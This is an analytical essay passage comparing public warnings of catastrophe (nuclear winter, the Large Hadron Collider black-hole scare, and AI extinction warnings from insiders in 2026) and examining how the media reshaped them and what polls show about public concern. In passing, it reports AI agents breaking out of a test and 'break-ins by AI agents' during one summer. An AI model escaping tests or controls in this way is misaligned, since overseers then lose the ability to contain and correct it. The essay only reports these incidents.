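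Sagan then damaged his own case in January 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of Asia. Iraqi troops did set fire to hundreds of wells, and smoke darkened the sky over the Gulf, but little of it reached the stratosphere and the disruption in Asia did not happen. He later admitted the mistake in print. Oil wells in a desert are a poor test of burning cities, and researchers still disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would send into the stratosphere, but both points are harder to remember than a failed public prediction.

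The effect of the nuclear winter warning on policy is hard to determine. Ronald Reagan told the *New York Times* in February 1985 that, according to many reputable scientists, a nuclear war could end with no winner because it would wipe out the Earth as we know it. He compared the effects to a volcanic eruption that had brought snow in July. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. But the Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the possibility of nuclear winter gave no reason to change its strategy. The world's stockpile peaked at around 70,000 warheads in 1986 and is now about 12,000. The failing Soviet economy and the Chernobyl disaster, which frightened both governments, could also explain the cuts. Politicians tend to give noble reasons for their decisions afterwards, so Gorbachev's remark is decent evidence that the warning reached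 him but weak evidence that it changed what he did.

### A black hole near Geneva

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN, the European physics laboratory, was about to switch on near Geneva. They argued that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strange matter" that would turn the Earth into more strange matter. In August a group that included the German chemist Otto Rössler asked the European Court of Human Rights to halt the start-up, and the court refused.

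Five physicists had reviewed the collider's safety for CERN that June and concluded that it posed no danger. They argued mainly that cosmic rays hit the Earth's atmosphere with even more energy than the collider can produce. Over the planet's history, these collisions have equalled about 100,000 complete LHC programmes without destroying the Earth.

That argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would shoot through the Earth at nearly the speed of light, while the collider's beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there might be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this by studying white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would stop even the fast black holes. Cosmic rays have been hitting these stars for billions of years, and astronomers can see that the stars survive.

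Explaining this to the public was harder. In quantum theory almost anything has some probability, however small. The theorist Nima Arkani-Hamed told the *New York Times* that there was a minuscule chance the collider "might make dragons that might eat us up". He meant that the worry was silly, but a literal reader could think he was confirming the danger. Saying "zero" is clearer but not strictly true, and critics can answer a figure like Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ by saying that the calculation might be wrong. Wagner made a much worse mistake by overstating the risk. He told *The Daily Show* in 2009 that the disaster would either happen or not happen, so the best guess was one in two. The same reasoning would give each of a die's six faces a 50 per cent chance of coming up, although the six chances must add up to 100 per cent.

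On 1 September 2008 *The Sun* announced that the end of the world was due in nine days, and the *Daily Mail* asked "Are we all going to die next Wednesday?" On that Wednesday engineers only sent protons around the ring. They had planned no collisions, so there was no danger that day even if Wagner's theory was right. An electrical fault then stopped the collider for over a year, and the first collisions, in November 2009, received far less attention.

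The scare over the collider may have done harm. News outlets in India and Britain reported that a 16-year-old girl in Madhya Pradesh had killed herself, and that her father blamed television programmes about the end of the world. His account alone can't establish the cause. Scientists connected with the project also received threats. The physicist Brian Cox responded with a crude insult for anyone who believed the collider would destroy the world. The insult probably didn't change their minds.

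The Hawaii court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeals court agreed in 2010, so no American judge ruled on the physics. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this is weak evidence of safety, because even if the risk had been 1 in 1,000 a year, the Earth would have had about a 98 per cent chance of lasting this long. The survival of dense stars is much stronger evidence.

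### One sentence in 2023, a book in 2025

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, which is quoted in full in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026). The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They gave no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, which is presumably why so many people could agree to sign.

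The BBC reported the statement under a headline saying that AI "could lead to extinction", a fair summary. Objections came within days. The Star published an interview with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, as *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023). In June *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Governments responded with a summit in Britain that autumn, but discussion of the subject then faded. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described a public that no longer talked about the end of the world and had started using AI for tasks such as planning children's birthday parties.

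Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, put the case far more strongly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They are close to certain that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, though they do not claim to know the year. They want an international agreement to stop the work, which gives readers a specific proposal to support.

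The book sold well but got some bad reviews. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, recalls that the *New York Times* likened it to Scientology. In his own, kinder review, he praised the book as a call to take AI risk seriously but found its account of how AI would kill everyone unconvincing.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the developers of AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In the second statement, he was reporting his colleagues' view that this was possible.

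Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had not resigned, replied that Coxon was correct. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both men and their colleague Samuel Marks. Two days later Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported similar words from Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who had long expected a gradual and safe transition. They were not all warning of the same thing:

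| Speaker | Outcome | By when | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | Its developers believe it "could" |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Marks | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | "The next few years" | "Could" |
| Christiano | Irreversible loss of control, in which most people could die | "The very near term" | "Meaningful risk" |

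Hubinger's warning was the boldest of these because it included a number and a time limit. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that Hinton and others had given similar odds for years, but the 10 to 20 per cent that Hinton gave the BBC in 2024 covered three decades. In the 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment within a hundred years at 5 per cent. Hubinger claimed at least twice that risk in a tenth of the time, and for extinction alone. He feared systems that improve themselves but said the danger from current models was low, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026).

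Coxon's post passed 150 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with posts about two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million. One person can view a post many times, so these figures don't show how many people each post reached, but the gap is large enough to need explaining.

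Lichtenberg's explanation is mostly timing. Opinion had turned against data centres that spring, so there was already an angry audience, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test. He also thinks luck played a part. In what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*, a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more people repeat it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, and a small early advantage can decide which of two similar posts spreads widely. Hubinger's reply probably mattered too. The writer Cal Newport found it more shocking than the resignation, because former employees had made such claims before.

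The political reaction crossed party lines. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", while Bernie Sanders, on the left, promised a bill to pause AI development. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the whole thing a "doom loop" and thought the free market and cooperation with government could deal with any harms. The Pentagon was in a court dispute with Anthropic at the time. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for pacing the most advanced AI. Six days later, the company announced that outside evaluators would work inside it.

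Parra-Orlandoni (2026), in *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between*, sees two vocabularies in use that week. People who speak of danger want to know what must never happen and who is to blame, while people who speak of risk want audits and thresholds. An audit sounds evasive to someone who has just heard that everyone may die, though it may still be the useful part of the response. Two American bills that The Next Web describes differ in a similar way. The FRONTIER Act would establish oversight of advanced models, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would halt advanced development until safety rules were in place.

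### How "could" became a date

Most news reports kept the "could". Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, a report for the Associated Press, even weakened the claim. In her version, only "some" of those working on AI believed it could "threaten human life". Other reports strengthened the claim. The Week's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described Coxon as warning that the AI race "is accelerating towards human extinction by the end of the decade", which gives an outcome and a date without the "could".

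Several outlets also confused the two deadlines. "By the end of the decade" means by about 2030, while "within the next decade" means by September 2036. Axios wrote that all three Anthropic researchers had warned about "this decade", although Hubinger's estimate covered the period to 2036. HotHardware's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* made the opposite mistake and attributed Hubinger's deadline to the man who quit. The headline of Williamson (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, seems to combine Coxon's verb and Hubinger's date in a single quotation, though the article quotes Coxon correctly. If Hubinger's risk were exactly 10 per cent and spread evenly over the ten years, the risk by the end of 2030 would be about 4.4 per cent.

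A subtler error is to add a second uncertainty to a probability. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported a 10 per cent chance that AI *could* kill everyone, while Hubinger meant a 10 per cent chance that it *would*. Suppose an engineer sees a 10 per cent chance that a bridge is unsound, and one in five unsound bridges collapses. There is then a 10 per cent chance that the bridge could collapse, but only a 2 per cent chance that it will. Read strictly, the CBS wording understates Hubinger's claim, though hardly anyone reads a headline that strictly.

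Critics also helped to establish 2030 as the date. Marcus denied in his title that AI would kill all humans by 2030, although he reports in the article that Coxon had told the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper only that humanity "might" not be here in five years. It is easier to deny that extinction will happen than that it might, and someone who agrees with Marcus that it won't happen by 2030 could still put the chance at 3 per cent.

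In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) explains what would make such a deadline credible. Someone who forecasts dangerous abilities by 2030 needs further arguments to show that companies will deploy the systems, that safeguards will fail and that everybody will die, all by the same year. He asks editors to state near the top what kind of evidence supports an alarming claim and to keep the qualifying words in headlines. This is good advice and takes almost no effort to follow. It would not have solved the whole problem here, because Coxon's original sentence put "kill us all" and "end of the decade" next to each other, and readers remember those phrases more easily than "could".

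Speakers and listeners may understand even an accurate number differently. Inside a lab, according to Axios, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, and one expert in its explainer on these estimates calls them a gut feeling. People outside the lab hear the number as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Their reading isn't obviously mistaken. If Hubinger really believes the number, the comparison with aircraft is fair. Otherwise, he should have given a range.

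### Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that the warning can also be an advertisement. AI companies worth a trillion dollars or more need investors to believe that they own the most powerful technology in history, he argues, and saying that AI could wipe out civilisation makes it sound that powerful. It also implies that AI can easily handle everyday tasks such as email. Other critics add that the biggest companies would gain from regulation that keeps out smaller rivals.

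Coxon's own case doesn't fit this well. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owns a stake in OpenAI, but he accused the company of irresponsibility in the same post.

An insider who gives up money to issue a warning is more likely to be sincere, because a cynic is unlikely to do so. Suppose a reader thinks an insider is equally likely to be sincerely afraid or not, that 20 per cent of the frightened speak out, and that 10 per cent of the others do so because it helps the share price. An insider who gives a warning is then 67 per cent likely to be sincere. If speaking out meant losing his shares, and only 1 per cent of the cynics but still 20 per cent of the frightened would do it, he would be 95 per cent likely to be sincere. But none of this bears on whether the fear is justified, since a person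 can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief.

Market evidence doesn't settle whether the AI warnings are marketing, either. Lennard notes that AI stocks fell during the alarm, and David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, demanded that Anthropic pause its flotation until someone had investigated the claims. Neither would help a company promote itself. But a month later, according to Serazio, Anthropic was still aiming for a trillion-dollar flotation. Marcus believes that a decade of doom talk has made the companies richer, with investors adding billions after each scare. He may be right, but over the same years the models improved enormously and revenue soared, which would attract investors anyway.

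Serazio says the pitch works whether or not anyone intends it. That makes his argument hard to refute, but also less damaging to the warnings, since a true warning could sell shares too. Price thinks attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm are mostly noise, and that a good safety procedure filters them out unless they bear on credibility. This was easy with the collider, because outsiders could check the physicists' arguments about white dwarfs without considering who employed them. The AI researchers' warnings rest partly on unreleased models and private conversations, which outsiders cannot check, so the researchers' interests matter more.

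### Whose story it is and what it leaves out

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists hardly asked where the claim came from and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the industry has spent years teaching the public to react like this by talking about geniuses building machines that nobody else can understand.

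Ball is right that knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on how civilisations end. His stronger claim, that the industry imposed the story, doesn't fit the history well. He mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and both men were academics, as is Bengio. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, half a century before OpenAI existed. It is fairer to say that the companies adopted an old story and gave it a much bigger audience.

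Lennard objects to what the story leaves out. She argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction gives them a convenient way to avoid addressing the harms AI already does, and that they turned to it just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign in their experiments that headlines about extinction make readers less worried about present harms. The two worries even seem to have reinforced each other in September 2026, if Lichtenberg is right that anger about data centres gave Coxon his audience. But Lennard's point is partly about what executives have to answer for, which experiments on readers don't test.

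Emily Forlini (2026) complained, more practically, that Coxon never said what anyone should do, which isn't quite accurate. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he suggested that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models, and he urged researchers at the labs to demand different conditions. But he offered nothing an ordinary reader could do right away, whereas Sagan had asked for fewer warheads, which any voter could understand.

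### The missing scenario and the low bar

Marcus makes the most direct objection. He told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. He accepts that AI brings serious risks, including cyberattacks and disinformation, and he found Coxon believable about what people inside the companies think. But he argues that even if a superintelligent machine had the motive to kill everyone, someone would still have to explain how motive and intelligence would lead to that result, and he has never seen that done well. The RAND researchers who tried found that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, though they could not rule it out.

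Price thinks objections like this misplace the burden of proof. Criminal courts make the prosecution prove its case because convicting an innocent person is such a serious mistake. With a possible catastrophe, he argues, the serious mistake is to ignore a real danger, so the people who want to dismiss the danger should have to prove their case. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold could make the rubber seals in its boosters fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled", managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 flights, while its engineers thought the risk was closer to 1 in 100. Over the programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

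Two years before Coxon resigned, Price criticised the *Nature* editorial, which had dismissed "fearmongering narratives". He doubts that its editors had the expertise to be so sure. Bengio takes a similar view, and *Fortune* quotes him as saying that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

The argument is a convincing reason to investigate a danger, but it doesn't establish what to believe and is a much less clear guide to what to do, because a response can also harm people. The reduction in risk needed to justify a response depends on the harm and expense of that response. Suppose a five-year pause in AI delayed medical advances that would have saved 2 million lives a year. The delay would lead to 10 million deaths, so counting only people now alive, the pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.12 percentage points to be worth it. A study of the danger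 that cost a few million dollars would be worthwhile for a vastly smaller reduction.

By Price's rule, Wagner also deserved a hearing, because the catastrophe he warned of could hardly have been larger, and in effect he got one. CERN's physicists examined the black hole mechanism he proposed, found that observations of white dwarfs ruled it out, and published their reasoning. Nobody has yet found comparable evidence against an AI catastrophe. Marcus would say that the people who fear AI haven't specified a mechanism precisely enough to check. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, proposed sixty years ago, has still not had an examination like CERN's.

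### What three famous cases can prove

It is hard to draw general lessons from these cases because they are all famous, and a warning that nobody noticed can't become a well-known example. A different selection would also suggest a different lesson. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told central bankers that financial innovation had made a "catastrophic meltdown" more likely. As Parra-Orlandoni recounts, Rajan's audience all but dismissed him, and the crash came three years later. Someone who knew only about Rajan and *Challenger* might conclude that people always ignore experts until it is too late, while someone who knew only about the collider and the Kuwaiti oil fires might conclude that predictions of doom fail.

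The three cases also differ in too many ways to show which differences affected the coverage. It could have been affected by Sagan's television fame and the definite policy he promoted, by the collider's start date, or by the public support Coxon got from colleagues. The three resignation posts about AI allow a closer comparison, because Leike, Sharma and Coxon were all safety-minded insiders leaving a leading company with a similar complaint. Coxon's post got at least 25 times as many views as Leike's, so the message alone can't explain its reach. But the comparison doesn't show how much of that reach was due to timing, to Hubinger or to chance.

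Coxon's post refutes the claim that the public and politicians will not listen to talk of extinction, since one counterexample is enough. The collider case shows that a date can reach the headlines even when nearly every expert says there is no danger. The same thing happened in 2026, this time with experts warning of danger. Measuring how often this happens would require a count, for example of every report on Coxon's post in its first week, sorted by whether it kept the word "could". Nobody seems to have published one. View counts can't replace it, because they don't measure whether anyone who saw the post changed their mind about AI.

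## What opinion polls show about public concern

Poll questions about AI measure four different things. *Concern* is how worried people are, and *estimated likelihood* is how probable they think the danger is. *Salience* is how highly they rank an issue among the problems they care about. *Support for policy* is what they want governments or companies to do. One person can give very different answers to the four. For example, a woman who lives by a river may worry about floods, think one unlikely this year, care more about her rent, and still vote for a flood wall.

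### Why the figures run from 22 to 73 per cent

The highest figure for Americans comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. In that poll, 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, in a poll for Politico, the polling firm Public First asked how likely advanced AI was to destroy humanity. Seventeen per cent called it "almost certain", 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026), while 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

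Other polls from 2026 gave much lower figures:

| Month | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| March | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| May–June | Agree that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die | 22% |
| May–June | Think it likely that AI will make humanity extinct | 27% |
| September | See at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
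| September | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Opinion may have shifted over those six months, but wording alone can produce gaps this large. In an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll release, also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 80 per cent of Americans told interviewers in late March that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI. About a week later, YouGov (2026) asked people to tick as many feelings about advances in AI as they liked from a list, and only 47 per cent ticked "concerned".

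Quinnipiac's September question is easy to say yes to, because "could" and "potentially" soften the claim and a threat to survival need not end in extinction. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent can honestly be somewhat concerned. Only 22 per cent accepted the statement that YouGov (2026) took from Eliezer Yudkowsky without naming him. That statement allows no exceptions, so someone who gives extinction a 40 per cent chance should reject it.

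Answers to two other September polls can depend on how people read a single word. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but "harm" would include an AI agent shutting down one hospital. In Britain, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". A Briton who puts the chance at 5 per cent could choose either word. An earlier YouGov poll in Britain used softer wording, much like Quinnipiac's, and got a similar result, with 75 per cent concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity.

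Another problem is *agreement bias*, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them. Pollsters can detect it by giving half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. If 60 per cent of one half agree that AI will do great harm, and 55 per cent of the other half agree that it won't, then at least 15 per cent of people would agree with both statements. A survey from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found majorities agreeing that AI will have harmful unintended outcomes (69.5 per cent) and valuable ones (51.7 per cent). That could be agreement bias, or respondents could sensibly expect both. The bias can't be overwhelming, because half of YouGov's respondents disagreed with Yudkowsky's statement. Any agreement bias in that poll would make the 22 per cent who agreed with him an overestimate.

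For these reasons, any single percentage is a poor measure of how many people expect AI to destroy humanity. The answers of the 17 per cent who told Public First it was "almost certain" are especially hard to interpret, because the median American in Coleman and colleagues' survey put the chance of human extinction from any cause this century at 5 per cent. Some of the 17 per cent may have been thinking of a much longer period, and others may have wanted to express anger at AI companies.

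### Whether people have heard of the danger

The polls suggest that the public is aware of the risk, even with generous allowance for question wording. Only a quarter of Quinnipiac's respondents were unconcerned about human survival. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 69 per cent of Americans had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

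People could still know that experts are worried about AI and know little else about it. In the March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. Knowledge may increase concern, or concern may have led some people to read about AI. People also rated their own knowledge, which they may have misjudged. Even among those who said they knew hardly anything, 70 per cent were at least somewhat concerned, so few people would learn anything new from a campaign that only warned that AI might be dangerous.

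The public seems to picture the danger differently from the researchers who resigned or spoke out in September. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. The public's view may be reasonable, since people have used earlier weapons against each other and no machine has yet started a war. But the 33 per cent isn't the share who fear AI agents, because the question made people choose between the two. Many of those who chose human misuse may fear AI agents too. Only 2 per cent volunteered that neither would do harm, far fewer than the 25 per cent who weren't concerned about survival.

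### What changed, and when

Pollsters have to repeat the same question to track changes in opinion, but Our World in Data notes that long-running, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare. The most relevant trend comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent by 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent.

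Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives:

| | More harm | More good |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% |

Nearly all the change in opinion came before the September warnings. Young adults had also grown more worried by June, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026). The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the small fall by September could be sampling error.

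The Reuters/Ipsos polls were the closest ones before and after Coxon's resignation on 8 September. In August, 36 per cent of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society. In the poll that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent did, the highest share since the question was first asked in March. Reuters called this a new high in anxiety, but the 3-point rise could be due to chance, because the margin of error is about 3 points for each poll and about 4 points for the difference between them.

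Neither question was about extinction, though. A person could become much more afraid of what AI will do in 2035 without changing her mind about how it affects her daily life now. YouGov's reports from September do describe rising worry. They include *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which was published in the week of the warnings. The safest reading is that the warnings produced no large, immediate change in how Americans judge AI's present effects, though they may have changed fears about the future more.

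Later polls can't simply be added to this series. KFBK News Radio's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reports that in October, 57 per cent of Americans told ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos that AI was bad for society. That is 18 points above the Reuters/Ipsos figure from three weeks earlier, and Ipsos worked on both polls. The gap should not be read as a surge, because half of the Reuters respondents gave neither a positive nor a negative answer, while the October question apparently left far fewer people undecided. The same month, 64 per cent of Americans said in an Associated Press poll that AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

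Even a clear jump in concern after 8 September wouldn't show that Coxon or Evan Hubinger had caused it. That same week, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. People were also still hearing about the summer's break-ins by AI agents, and an election was two months away. Comparing people who had followed the news with people who hadn't wouldn't isolate the cause either, because people already worried about AI are more likely to read about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has a better design for measuring change because it surveys the same people each time. It has published results for February–March and June–July (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). A third round could show which individuals had changed their minds since September, but researchers would need a randomised experiment to find out why.

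### Worried about AI, but more worried about other things

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But in this and other polls, about 60 per cent said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

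A year later, an American poll measured both how likely people thought AI was to cause human extinction and how high a priority they gave it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent of the 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

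The poll recorded only voters' top two issues, so it can't show that voters who left AI out don't care about it. Someone who ranks AI third, behind the cost of living and healthcare, is counted the same as someone who never thinks about it. The figures also imply that only about 2 per cent of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two, so most of the 6 per cent who chose AI must have had other reasons, perhaps jobs or data centres.

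British data are consistent with this, though less directly. When Britain's statistics office, the ONS (2026), asked people in June 2026 to name important issues facing the country, with several answers allowed, 88 per cent named the cost of living, 78 per cent the National Health Service and 70 per cent the economy. Concern about AI doesn't keep people from using it either. An autumn article from YouGov is titled *Britons are concerned about AI but half still use it every week*.

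Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. He compares it with abortion in America, where polls did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court had overturned it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis would make AI a priority. People may see the threat to jobs as similarly distant. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 per cent of those in work were concerned about their own.

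Low salience is the best supported of the supposed obstacles, because it appears in different countries and with different ways of asking. This fits Coleman and colleagues' finding that Americans ranked extinction sixth of eight issues. However, all of these rankings predate September 2026, and AI may have moved up since.

### How far the parties disagree

The YouGov trend looks like a clear case of an issue becoming partisan. The gap between liberals and conservatives grew from 3 points in 2023 to 17 points by 2026, and the order of the two groups reversed. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans.

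Other researchers see much less division. Travis M., writing for Clearer Thinking, found that in American data from October 2025, political views had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. According to the Wisconsin survey, too, AI is not a polarised issue.

Most Republicans are concerned about AI, though less strongly than Democrats. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans were very concerned, a gap of 21 points. The gap narrowed to 11 points when those who were somewhat concerned were included, with totals of 89 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans. In the Politico poll, 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 per cent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain.

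Some Republicans may be following Trump, who has played down the danger. That would also fit 2023, when a Democrat was president and conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried than liberals. The polls can't confirm this explanation, and it wouldn't explain why conservative concern stayed level instead of falling.

### Distrusting the companies, believing the warning

Several polls have found distrust of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 24 per cent of respondents had a lot of trust or some trust in the companies' leaders, and 45 per cent had none. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent said the companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the big AI firms.

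In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, and 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. People can consistently distrust AI companies and believe them when they admit that their products are dangerous.

Who gives the warning still matters to some audiences. Engagious (2026) tested a political message telling people to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Distrust is therefore an obstacle for a campaign that relies on chief executives, at least with conservatives, and probably a bigger one for companies that ask to regulate themselves.

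People also don't have much faith in the politicians who might regulate AI. In the October ABC poll, about half trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26 per cent preferred the Democrats and 19 per cent preferred the Republicans.

### Support for rules

Most Americans want AI to be regulated. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent favour making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development, while 9 per cent are opposed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 per cent think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

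Support for stopping AI development depends on which alternatives a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent said AI was "good enough" and companies should pause, while 31 per cent wanted them to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. The Quinnipiac poll is a better guide to what people want because the Politico question had no good option for those who wanted slower progress. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it.

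People may support controls on AI without fearing extinction. Engagious tested six policies, and respondents backed them whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The measures it describes include a "kill switch" for AI in a crisis and stronger export controls on AI chips. This weakens the case for centring every campaign on extinction, though support for a kill switch doesn't imply support for an international ban on superintelligence.

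Respondents also give up nothing by saying yes to a pollster. Quinnipiac mentioned slower development as a consequence of safety standards, but not higher bills or a lost job. AI's low ranking matters most, because Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on issues to which the public gives little priority. If only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their top two issues, a senator has little to fear from voting against rules that 86 per cent of people want.
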